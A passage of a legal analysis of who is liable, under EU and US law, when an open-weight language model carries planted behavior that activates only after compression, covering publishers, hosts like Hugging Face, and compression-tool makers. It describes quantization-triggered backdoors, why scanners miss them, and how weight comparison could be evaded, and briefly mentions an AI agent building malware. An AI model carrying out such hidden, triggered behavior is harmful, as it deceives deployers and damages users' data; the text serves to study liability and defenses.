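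The better view is that weights are software. Unlike an e-book, which can mislead only people who read it, weights determine what a computer does. Recital 13 refers to damage that software causes "through its execution", and running a model means calculating with its weights. The recital also lists AI systems as software, and a language model has no abilities without its weights. No court has ruled on this yet.

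The customer may not need a court to rule that the weights are software. Under Article 8(1)(b), the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible". According to recital 36, a component must itself be a product if someone integrated it outside the final manufacturer's control, but here the software company deliberately built the model into its assistant. The publisher could therefore be liable for the weights as a component. Someone who runs the weights at home with a free engine does not have this alternative.

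The publisher has a matching defense in Article 11(1)(f), under which a component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The publisher could say that the company designed its assistant around a 4-bit model. But in the hypothetical test, a clean base model compressed the same way rarely gave insecure answers, so the design was safe with ordinary weights.

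### Whether a free release is exempt

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A model that is free to download qualifies only if it is also open-source and its release is non-commercial.

Under recital 14, software counts as open only if its source code is openly shared and users are free to use, modify and redistribute it. Many publishers release a model's weights but not its training data or training program. The Directive does not specify whether the weights or the training materials are the equivalent of source code, and most of these releases can be exempt only if the weights are. A license that forbids commercial use, or requires separate permission above a certain number of users, probably disqualifies a release either way. The European Commission treats both restrictions as disqualifying under the AI Act, which describes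 open-source licenses in similar words.

Whether a release is commercial depends on its purpose and circumstances. Under recital 14, a nonprofit's free release normally falls outside the Directive. But a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service is probably acting commercially.

A publisher can lose the exemption if an advertiser pays for the brand name that appears in the compressed model's answers, because the publisher is then making money from the free download. A hobbyist who sabotages a model for amusement can be exempt, since the exemption does not depend on good faith, but still faces claims for intentional harm and possible prosecution. The customer also keeps her claim against the software company.

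### Which losses count

The Directive covers only the kinds of damage listed in Article 6, so the same planted behavior can lead to full compensation for one victim and nothing for another.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive? | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Private photographs deleted | Yes | Contract, fault |
| Files used partly for work deleted | No | Contract, fault |
| Laptop used privately and for work damaged | Yes | Contract, fault |
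| Medically recognized psychological harm | Yes | Fault |
| Business client's lost sales | No | Contract, intentional harm |
| Personal data leaked | No | Data protection law |
| The assistant itself is useless | No | Contract |

A laptop is excluded only if its owner uses it exclusively for work, but files are excluded if the owner uses them for work at all. If the customer sold prints of some of her photographs, she could claim at most for the others. According to Recital 22, lawmakers chose the stricter rule for files to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits over data.

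National law determines how to calculate the compensation. The compensation must cover all material losses resulting from the listed damage, and member states may not cap it. If a popular model deletes files on thousands of private computers, the publisher's total liability could be very large even if each claim is small.

### The later-defect defense

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The publisher could submit many tests that the published model passed. These results may well be accurate, but they do not show that the model had no defects.

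When a court judges whether a product is defective, it considers the product's foreseeable use and, under Article 7(2)(d), the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, such as a compression tool. A model that writes destructive code only after ordinary compression is already defective when the publisher uploads it, just as a tire that bursts only at high speed is defective before it is sold. The same applies to the deceived publisher, because the Directive does not require a publisher to have known what was in the weights.

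The defense might succeed if only an obscure compression method activates the behavior, or if a stranger planted it in a copy after release. Even then, Article 11(2) removes the defense if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. That could include an altered version that the publisher approved for distribution.

### The development-risk defense

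The development-risk defense, in Article 11(1)(e), covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the old directive, the Court of Justice added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. Papers that anyone can read online meet that condition.

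A dishonest publisher knew about the planted behavior, so it can hardly argue that the behavior was undiscoverable. A publisher that was itself deceived has a stronger argument, but mainly when the behavior requires a secret trigger as well as compression. In that case, the defense has a real chance of succeeding if national law allows it.

The Directive's text does not support the claim by Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, that companies cannot use this defense for defects in software within their control. Article 11(2) limits only the later-defect defense. The publisher's control can still matter, because the relevant period includes the time the product was within the manufacturer's control, and recital 19 extends that control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A publisher that keeps issuing new versions may therefore have to follow the research after the first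 release.

### Why disclaimers fail

Open licenses usually say that the publisher supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability. Such a clause has no effect against an injured person with a claim under the Directive. Article 15 bars any contractual limit on that liability, and the customer never agreed to the publisher's license anyway.

Under recital 31, information supplied with an otherwise defective product cannot make it safe, so a warning that "compressed versions may behave unexpectedly" would not excuse the publisher of a model that deletes files. An honest warning can still be useful in a negligence claim if it lists for deployers the formats the publisher tested and those it did not.

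Disclaimers have more effect between businesses. The software company may have accepted the license when it downloaded the model, which could limit its claim against a publisher that was itself deceived. The license should not protect a dishonest publisher, because German law does not let anyone exclude liability in advance for their own intentional acts, and California law has a similar rule. In American product liability, sellers generally cannot disclaim liability for injuries to people, but they may be able to disclaim it for property damage or financial loss.

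### Documentation under the AI Act

When a developer uploads its own general-purpose model to someone else's repository, the European Commission considers the developer, not the host, to be the provider under the AI Act. The Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is more than 10²³ training operations, and the model in the earlier calculation took about seven times that number.

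The provider's technical documentation must normally describe its tests of the model and their results. An open-source provider is exempt from keeping this documentation, and from informing companies that build on the model, if the model poses no systemic risk and the provider offers it free of charge and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The AI Office can fine a provider that breaches the duties that apply to it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

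The AI Act's exemption is broader than the one in the Product Liability Directive. A company that offers a free model alongside optional paid support or a premium version can keep the AI Act exemption, because the Commission does not regard this as monetizing the free model. The same company may well be acting commercially under the Directive. A publisher can therefore be exempt from documenting its tests but still be strictly liable for harm caused by defects those tests would have found.

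The information on usage must at least describe the model's capabilities and limitations and, where applicable, the right configuration for its intended uses. A careful publisher would mention compression there. The Commission's guidelines do not expressly require test results for compressed forms, so an exempt publisher can probably say nothing about them without breaking the Act. Because the software company builds on the model, it can complain to the AI Office if it suspects a breach.

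### Models as products in the United States

American law has no general rule on whether software is a product. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the question as unsettled for AI models too. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court treated a ride-hailing app as a product. In 2023, a California state court declined to treat social media platforms as products, though it allowed negligence claims. All three cases concerned finished services, and a file of weights that needs someone else's software to run is harder to classify.

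Even if weights are a product, product liability law covers only those who sell or commercially distribute them. Ramakrishnan thinks a company arguably distributes a model commercially if it releases the weights for business advantage. He argues that the law almost certainly doesn't cover a release without any commercial motive, and he opposes extending it to such releases. If it were extended, an innocent hobbyist who builds a free app on the model could become liable along with its developer, because everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product.

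He also doubts that product liability suits AI models. Jurors in California may have to compare a product's design with a safer alternative, but training produces weights by trial and error, and nobody designs them in the ordinary sense. This objection is weak against the dishonest publisher, who did design the planted behavior, and the safer alternative is the same model without it. The objection is stronger for the deceived publisher, whose possible mistake was too little testing. A jury can judge that more directly under negligence law, which applies whether or not the release was commercial.

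In negligence cases, American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers owe a duty of care even for economic or emotional injury if a model behaves much like a person committing serious wrongdoing. He would also let a jury infer negligence from such behavior without further proof of what the developer did wrong. Both proposals would help the two victims in the example, but courts would first have to adopt them.

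Legislation has changed little of this so far. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal liability claim. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The publisher could still dispute causation there and blame the person who compressed the model.

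### The hijacked account

If a thief takes over a publisher's account, the publisher can rely on Article 11(1)(a) of the Directive, which exempts a manufacturer that did not place the product on the market. The publisher has to prove this, so login records and a signed archive of the genuine weights would help. The thief's use of its name should not make the publisher liable, since the Directive covers people who put their own name on a product or authorize someone else to do so.

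The defense does not protect a company that releases a model in which an employee secretly planted behavior. The company placed the product on the market, and under strict liability it is responsible even if its management did not know about the behavior. A hijacked publisher could also lose the defense by leaving the file online under its name after learning of the theft.

Negligence is the greater risk for the hijacked publisher. According to Ramakrishnan, American law recognizes a general duty of reasonable care that can include not enabling someone else's crime. Courts sometimes make exceptions, but they are less likely to when the stolen thing is dangerous and the harm is severe and highly foreseeable. He cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court held that a laboratory must guard its anthrax against theft. A coding model is far less dangerous than anthrax,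 so a court might require less of its publisher. But two-factor login costs almost nothing, and an account whose uploads reach a million users should have more protection than a reused password.

The recitals of the EU's 2013 cybercrime directive encourage member states to provide for liability where an organization has clearly failed to protect itself adequately against attacks. Under the same recitals, the cost of protection should be proportionate to the likely damage. National law determines whether the customer can sue on this basis.

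### What an honest publisher could do

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a publisher cannot recall weights once people have copied them. License terms are also hard to enforce, so a ban on compression would achieve little. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models therefore encourages open publishers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling users about risks.

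The obvious safeguard here is to test the model in the forms in which people will run it. Suppose the publisher compresses it to the nine GGUF formats used in the 2025 experiments, plus LLM.int8() and NF4, and gives each copy 200 prompts. That makes 2,200 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and about 2 operations per weight per token, the test takes

2,200 × 500 × 2 × 8 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations

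Testing a model's compressed versions takes less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model further on 50 million tokens. If 2% of the answers in one compression format are harmful, a test with 200 independent prompts will miss the problem less than 2% of the time, provided that the tester recognizes a harmful answer. A publisher who builds on someone else's model should run the same test on that model first, to avoid spending money on training a model that already has harmful behavior hidden in it. The test probably won't find behavior that needs a secret trigger.

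The publisher should then publish the results for each format, including the poor ones, and list the formats it did not test. It could also release official compressed copies, with signatures and a record of the tool and settings used. Google released compressed copies of its Gemma 3 models in 2025, and Alibaba offers them for many of its Qwen models. A deployer who uses an official copy runs the same file the publisher released, so any test results for that copy apply directly.

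A publisher that releases official compressed copies gives up some of its defenses. It can no longer argue that a stranger's compression caused the defect, and if the release is commercial, the publisher is plainly the manufacturer of the compressed copy. Its tests can also produce evidence against it. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can deter developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because records of that work help plaintiffs prove causation and knowledge. He believes strict liability would make this worse, and calls for regulation that ensures proper testing before release.

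This worry is reasonable, but avoiding tests is a poor strategy for a commercial publisher in the EU. A deceived publisher is strictly liable even if it never tested, and the development-risk defense depends on what anyone could have found. Testing gives the publisher a chance to withdraw the model before anyone is harmed. A non-commercial publisher faces only negligence claims, so it has less incentive to test. Courts could strengthen that incentive by treating published tests as evidence of care, even if the tests missed something.

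### Anonymous and foreign publishers

These duties are hard to enforce if nobody can find the publisher, who may have given the host only a username and a disposable email address. In the United States, a plaintiff can often sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to subpoena the host's records. Under the Directive, the three-year period for suing does not start while the injured person cannot know who is liable, but the ten-year limit keeps running, so a publisher who stays hidden long enough escapes this kind of claim.

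A foreign publisher who places a model on the EU market is subject to the Directive, but a customer who wins a judgment against the publisher may have to enforce it in the publisher's country. To spare claimants this trouble, Article 8(1)(c) also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU liable. If there is neither, a fulfillment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and ships goods, can be liable. This system works well for physical goods, but when a user downloads a model directly from a foreign publisher's page, there may be no importer, and nobody packs or ships anything.

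An authorized representative would close the gap, and the AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint one. But providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty too, unless the model poses a systemic risk. So a foreign company that gives away a model to promote its paid services can be liable under the Directive without having anyone in the EU whom the customer could sue instead.

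## What the hosting platform owes

If nobody can find the publisher, an injured person may seek compensation from the host, which stored and distributed the manipulated model. The host is easy to find and probably has some money. But EU and US law both protect companies that store other people's files. In the EU, that protection can end when someone reports the model.

### What Hugging Face scans for

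Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone uploads a change. If ClamAV finds an infected file, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* advises the owner to remove the file.

A second scan covers pickle, a common format for storing weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer runs while loading the model, so an attacker can add one that starts a harmful program. The scan reads the instructions without running them, lists the outside functions they would call and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and makes users responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

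Security companies add their own scanners. JFrog's checks whether any program code in a model file is malicious, since such code is often harmless, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Cisco supplies an updated ClamAV for all public files, and VirusTotal (2025) announced a partnership to study threats to AI models. But Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) criticizes the small warning tags and finds that people who download models have little or no protection against malicious files.

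These scans address a real danger. In November 2026 a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that two of the files contained a program for taking over Windows computers, placed after the weights.

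A model with planted behavior contains no malicious program for a scanner to find. Its file holds the same kinds of numbers as any other model's, and no individual weight looks suspicious. Hugging Face recommends safetensors, a simple format for storing weights, as a safer alternative to pickle, but the format doesn't change what the weights do. A scanner could recognize the fingerprint of a known bad model, but only after somebody had discovered the behavior. To discover it, the host would have to compress the model, run it and judge its answers.

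The free coding model in the example would therefore pass every scan and receive an "ok" badge. Hugging Face also describes a repository as "safe" again once the owner removes a suspicious file. An engineer could easily take "ok" or "safe" as a judgment on the model's behavior. A more accurate label would be "No malicious code found, compressed forms not tested."

### The EU exemption before a report

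The Digital Services Act, Regulation 2022/2065, sets the main rules for hosts (Council of the EU and European Parliament, 2022). Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content that a user has stored, as long as the host doesn't know about it or removes it quickly after finding out. In a claim for damages, the host also loses this protection if it ignores facts that make the illegality apparent.

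A host doesn't lose its exemption just by knowing in general that some users upload illegal content. The research on compression therefore doesn't remove the exemption, though it weakens a manufacturer's development-risk defense. Article 8 prohibits imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. Courts can still order a host to stop a particular infringement.

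A host that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable. Under recital 17, the Act determines only when a host cannot be liable, so the claimant still needs a separate rule that makes the host liable.

The AI Act is unlikely to impose a duty on the hosting platform, since the European Commission normally regards the uploader as the model's provider. The Commission treats the first upload to a public hub as placing the model on the market, which can trigger duties for the publisher but not the host. This changes if the host develops a model itself and releases it under its own name.

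The Product Liability Directive offers two narrow routes to holding a platform liable. Under Article 8(3) of the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2024) and the Parliament, a platform that acts as a distributor has a distributor's liability, with the same one-month deadline for naming a responsible business or its own supplier. But it is doubtful that a host "supplies" a model merely by storing it. A recital of the Cyber Resilience Act excludes the mere hosting of software on open repositories from "making available on the market", which the Directive defines in similar words. A court would probably follow that approach here.

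Article 8(4) extends the same rule to platforms on which consumers make contracts with traders. The extension applies only if the average consumer would believe that the product comes from the platform or someone under its control. Hugging Face puts the uploader's account name in front of the model's name, which makes that belief hard to justify. Many uploaders of free models also aren't traders.

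The rule could help someone who buys a commercial model for home use from a platform that sells the model under its own brand. It doesn't help the customer who lost her photographs, because she never dealt with the host.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders to collect each trader's name, address and proof of identity. A site that only offers free downloads from volunteers probably doesn't have to. A court can order the host to hand over a user's details, but under Article 10 the order can cover only information the host has already collected for its service. If that is just a username and a disposable email address, the order won't lead to the publisher.

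### Section 230 and the Amazon cases

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The main exceptions are for federal criminal law, certain intellectual property claims and sex trafficking. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* contrasts this immunity with the European rule, under which a host's liability depends on what it knows.

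No court has decided whether model weights are "information" under section 230, but the word is broad enough to include them. A plaintiff could try to avoid section 230 by suing the host as the seller of a defective product. Plaintiffs have tried this against Amazon over goods that other businesses sold on its marketplace, and the results differ by state.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and burned the buyer. Amazon had stored the battery, taken payment and shipped it. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable and that section 230 did not protect it. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a small child swallowed a battery from a remote control. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the product, even though it had stored and delivered it.

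In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a dog leash snapped back and blinded a woman in one eye. A federal appeals panel let her sue Amazon as a seller under Pennsylvania law but held that section 230 barred her claims about missing warnings. The full court later set the decision aside, and the parties settled.

Strict liability is unlikely for a host that offers free downloads, even in California. Like the defendant in *Bolger*, it stores and delivers the item, but it sells nothing and takes no commission, and a court would first have to accept that weights are a product. A host that charged for each download would have a weaker defense.

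Reporting a model to its host has less legal effect in America than in Europe. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity even after someone tells it about harmful material. Other courts have largely followed that decision. If the software company sends the same precise report to a European host and an American one, and both ignore it, the European host risks liability and the American one probably doesn't. But an American host may be liable if it promises to remove the model and then fails to do so. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), another federal appeals court allowed a claim based on such a promise.

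### What a report must contain

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The report should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and include the sender's name and email address and a statement of good faith. The report gives the host knowledge of the content only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

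A message that the coding model "deletes files" would probably fail this test. The software company should identify the exact model version, the compression tool and its settings. It should also attach its prompts and results, including those for a clean model compressed the same way. The host can then repeat the company's experiment without having to trust the company.

The Act refers only to a legal examination, but the main difficulty here is technical. A host could argue that it had no knowledge of the problem until it reproduced the result. That argument is fair for the day or two the work might take, but not for a month of inaction. Article 6 requires the host to act "expeditiously" but sets no fixed deadline.

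The illegality is easiest to recognize if the model deletes files, because EU countries must punish people who distribute software designed to damage data and intend it to be used that way. A planted brand name is harder to assess, because hidden advertising can break consumer law, but that may depend on who paid for it and who sees it. A researcher's clearly labeled demonstration may be legal even if the model behaves worse than in either of these cases.

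After deciding on a notice, the host must tell the sender its decision and give the uploader a statement of reasons for any removal. Larger platforms must also give both sides at least six months to challenge the decision. These rights matter to a publisher who hid nothing but whose model works badly after compression.

Hugging Face seems to vary in how quickly it acts. It disabled 13 repositories connected with an AI-run malware campaign on the same day (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026), but the five models that Malspark found were still online when Malspark published its results (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). The platform also removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed online (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Removing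 one model doesn't prove that the host knew about each of the others, but a claimant could use it to show that the host can act when it wants to.

### Finding the compressed and fine-tuned copies

When someone reports a model, the host gains knowledge only of the item identified in the report. By then, re-uploaders may have published dozens of compressed copies in which the hidden behavior is already active. If the host removes only the original model, in which the behavior is dormant, those copies remain available.

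| Copy | How the host can find it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Same file under another name | Identical fingerprint | Disable it |
| Compressed copy | Declared source, or comparison of the weights | Disable it, and restore it if tests find nothing |
| Model trained further from the original | Declared source, or similar weights | Warn users and test its compressed forms |
| Adapter made for the model | Declared source | Warn users; the adapter itself may be harmless |

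Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from and displays the declared relationships as a family tree. The tree is a convenient starting point, but an uploader can leave the field empty or enter false information.

The weights themselves are harder to disguise. With simple rounding, each original weight lies within half a step of its compressed value:

|original weight − compressed weight| ≤ *s* / 2

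With a step of 0.2, an original weight of 0.32 fits a compressed value of 0.4 because they differ by 0.08, which is less than half the step. If a weight from an unrelated model would fit by chance half the time, the probability that 100 independent weights all fit is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a host can compare millions of them. More refined compression methods move some weights further, so the host should look for a high share of matches rather than require every weight to fit. A determined re-uploader could defeat the comparison by rearranging parts of the model without changing its answers.

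A court's power to order such a search depends on how much judgment the search requires. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical posts, as well as equivalent posts that the host can find automatically without assessing each one itself. By analogy, an order could cover identical files and probably compressed copies that an automatic comparison identifies.

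That rule is harder to apply to fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may have removed the hidden behavior, as retraining the whole model did in the 2021 image experiments, or left it intact. The host would have to test each model to find out, and an order to test thousands of them would come close to general monitoring. A narrower order could cover only the most downloaded models.

Before removing anything, the host should keep a private copy of each file, its fingerprint and the upload records. Otherwise it may destroy the evidence that the software company needs against the publisher.

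### Warning people who already have the model

Removal doesn't help the software company, which already has a copy and will go on selling its assistant until somebody warns it. Article 32 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that learns a trader has sold an illegal product to inform the consumers who bought it through the platform in the previous six months. This rule doesn't cover the company, because the engineer was not a consumer and bought nothing.

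National negligence law may require more, especially if the host can easily contact the downloaders. It often can't, because anyone can download most public models without an account. The host can still replace the model's page with a permanent warning that gives the fingerprints of the affected files. A visitor who found an empty page would learn only that the model was gone. The host could also show the warning in its download software, which many companies run automatically.

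In America, section 230 may not protect a host that knows of a danger and doesn't disclose it. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the law did not bar a claim that a modeling website had failed to warn its users about two rapists. The site's owner allegedly knew about them from an outside source, and a warning would not have required it to remove any user's posts. The plaintiff still had to show that the owner had a duty to warn her under state law.

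The host should warn deployers as soon as it has confirmed that compressing a model activates planted behavior. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, describes how Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw secret until it has a fix. That practice suits accidental programming errors, but a publisher that planted a behavior already knows about it and may never supply a fix. Deployers, meanwhile, can protect themselves at once by switching to another model.

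If the behavior might endanger lives, as with the military translation models that confused friend and foe, Article 18 also requires the host to tell the police or judicial authorities promptly once it suspects a crime.

### When a host does more than store files

The European exemption protects a host that handles users' files neutrally, through technical and automatic processing. Under recital 18, a host loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the content. The exemption also doesn't cover content the host itself provides.

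#### Converting models

Hugging Face offers a converter called GGUF-my-repo. A user enters the name of any model on the platform, chooses a compression format and clicks a button, and the tool publishes the compressed copy in the user's account (Mintlify, *Converting models*). The user becomes a re-uploader without handling the weights. Hugging Face's *GGUF My Repo* page shows that the tool requests permission to write to the user's repositories and that a staff member has edited the tool's description.

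When the host converts the model, its computers activate the planted behavior, but its exemption from liability probably still applies. Services that only transmit or briefly cache data are exempt only if they don't modify it, but Article 6 sets no such condition for hosting. The conversion is also automatic, and the user chooses the model and the format. The host doesn't learn what the model will do by converting it.

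Hugging Face could not rely on the exemption if it chose popular models itself, compressed them and published the files under its own name, because it would then be providing the content. If it did so commercially, it could also be liable as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, like any business that puts its name on a compressed file.

Hugging Face moved closer to this position in February 2026, when ggml.ai, the company behind llama.cpp, joined it. According to gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026), the projects remain open-source and community-led, but compressed versions of new models should appear faster. Willison (2026) recalls that llama.cpp's original goal was to run a model at 4 bits on a MacBook. A host that employs the tool's developers can hardly claim that it didn't expect people to compress models, even if it knows nothing about a particular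 model.

#### Running models for customers

Hugging Face also rents out computers to run models, and its engineers have built llama.cpp into this service. If a customer picks the model and the compression settings, the host is providing ordinary cloud computing, which the Digital Services Act lists as a type of hosting. But if the host offers a ready-made service and compresses the model to save memory on its own machines, it decides how the model runs and sells the result. It is then much like the software company with its coding assistant, and the hosting exemption should not protect it.

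Customers of a ready-made service usually can't inspect the compressed copy, so the host should at least tell them which format it uses and when it switches to another. Their earlier tests may no longer apply after a switch.

#### Ranking and endorsing models

Under recital 22, a search function or automatic recommendations based on users' preferences don't give a host specific knowledge of illegal content. But in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace takes an active role if it helps sellers improve how their offers appear or promotes those offers. A host should therefore be able to list its most downloaded models safely, but running a paid campaign for a particular publisher's model is riskier.

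American courts disagree about whether section 230 covers a platform's recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that it does. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another treated a personalized recommendation of a dangerous video as the platform's own speech, which section 230 does not protect.

A badge that vouches for a model is even riskier for the host, because the badge is the host's own statement. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, even though it had neither made nor sold the shoes. A host that labeled a model "tested and safe" after only a virus scan could face a similar claim.

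### Testing the most downloaded models

Egashira and colleagues recommended in 2024 that hosts check how models behave after compression. A host could do this for its most downloaded models in the common formats. One host's test could protect all later downloaders, including small companies that would never run their own tests. The host already has the files and can see which compressed formats people use.

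On dri.es, Buytaert proposes a different division of responsibility, in which each party answers for what it controls. Model developers would be responsible for testing, distributors for a file's origin and integrity, and product builders for what the finished system may do. This works well when the publisher is honest, but a dishonest publisher won't report the behavior it planted, so somebody else has to test the model.

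The computation is affordable. Testing one model with 8 billion weights in eleven compressed forms takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, on the earlier estimate of 200 prompts for each form. For 1,000 such models, the total is

1,000 × 1.8 × 10¹⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 50 hours. In practice the work might take a hundred times as long, because some models are much larger and software rarely uses a chip's full capacity. Fifty chips could still finish it in about four days. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker mentions, makes it harder to argue that the platform lacks computing power. Staff to investigate suspicious results would probably cost more than the chips.

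False alarms are a more serious objection. JFrog complains that the platform's existing scanners already produce many of them. The highest false-alarm rate that Li and colleagues found for ordinary adapters was 4%. At that rate, if one of the 1,000 models were manipulated, the host would flag it along with about 40 clean ones, so a flagged model would have only a 1 in 41 chance of being manipulated. Testing all 226,310 GGUF repositories that Malspark counted would produce about 9,000 false alarms at the same rate.

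The host can reduce that number by comparing each flagged model with a clean relative compressed in the same way. It should also show the results to the publisher before making them public, unless users are in immediate danger. An unexplained warning could ruin a small publisher that, unlike a large company, has no staff to contest it.

Small publishers could suffer even without a false alarm. If only popular models are tested, cautious companies may avoid all the others, and new publishers will find it harder to become popular. Buytaert raises a similar concern about rules that only the largest AI companies can satisfy. Offering the same test free to any publisher who asks would reduce this problem, but it would also let dishonest publishers practice passing it. The host should therefore keep some of its prompts secret and limit how often a publisher can repeat the test.

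EU law neither requires this testing nor punishes a host for doing it. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host keeps its exemption from liability when it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care. But if a test reveals an illegal model, the host then knows about it and has to act, which may discourage some hosts from testing. A legal duty to test would be easier to justify if it covered only the models a host compresses or promotes itself, because the host would not have to monitor everything its users upload.

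A model can also pass the host's test and still contain behavior that needs a secret trigger, since ordinary prompts will rarely reveal it. The host should publish the test's date, the exact compression settings and the type of prompts used. It should also report a specific result, such as "no insecure code in 200 answers at 4 bits", instead of calling the model "safe", so that companies know what they still have to test themselves.

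## What the makers of compression and inference software owe

The host only stores the manipulated model, while the engine maintainer's software activates the dormant behavior. Yet in the example that software worked correctly. It rounded each weight as documented and would have made a sound copy of a sound model. Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, wrote in a March 2026 comment quoted by Willison (2026) that "a long chain of components" from different developers separates a user's request from the result, and that some part of it is very probably broken. He meant accidental errors, but planted behavior can cause harm even if every component after the weights works perfectly.

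### A correct tool and a poisoned input

In the example of the coffee beans that become poisonous only when roasted, the engine corresponds to the roasting machine. The machine isn't defective, because it heated the beans evenly to the temperature on its dial. To sue its maker, the roaster would need a different complaint, for instance that the maker knew such beans were in circulation and didn't warn anyone.

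The Product Liability Directive probably leads to a similar result. People routinely compress models from publishers they don't know, so a toolmaker can't dismiss that as misuse. But in the hypothetical test, a clean model gave only 8 insecure answers in 200 after the same compression, which suggests the tool is safe with ordinary models. It is also hard to name a safer way of rounding, since Google's TensorFlow Lite team concluded in response to Ma and colleagues that no adjustment of its software would prevent the attack.

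A claimant has a stronger case based on what the maker told users. A company that advertises its 4-bit copies as behaving "just like the original" raises the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. Leaving out a known risk could also count against it. But under Article 7(3), a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't prove a defect just by pointing to a rival tool that tests its own output.

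The software maker's liability also depends on whether the company ships the software. An engine that runs inside the assistant is a component, and its commercial maker can be liable alongside the company if the engine is defective. A tool that the engineer used once to make the compressed copy is not part of the assistant, so the customer would have to prove that the tool itself was a defective product. If volunteers supply the tool outside any commercial activity, the open-source exemption rules out a claim under the Directive.

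### The American component-parts doctrine

Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the seller of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and causes harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused harm.

In the *TMJ Implants* litigation (1996), patients sued DuPont because jaw implants containing its Teflon had broken down in their bodies. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont, which had supplied a material with many safe uses and had not designed the implants. The maker of a general-purpose compression tool is in much the same position. A vendor whose engineers choose the 4-bit format for a customer's assistant, adapt the inference engine to the model and approve the result faces a greater risk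 of liability, because it helped design the product.

Courts have also considered whether a manufacturer must warn about parts that other companies make. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court held that makers of pumps and valves were generally not liable for other companies' asbestos parts. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court set a stricter rule that applies only to maritime cases. Under that rule, a manufacturer must warn if its product requires another part, it knows or should know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realize this.

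An inference engine requires weights, and most users don't realize that compression can activate planted behavior. But running weights in an engine usually isn't dangerous, so even the *DeVries* test would probably not require a general warning. The case for a duty to warn becomes much stronger if someone sends the maker proof that a particular model contains planted behavior, because the maker then knows of a specific danger. This assumes that the software is a product and that its maker sells it. Otherwise, the claimant has to prove negligence.

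### Who pays the maintainers

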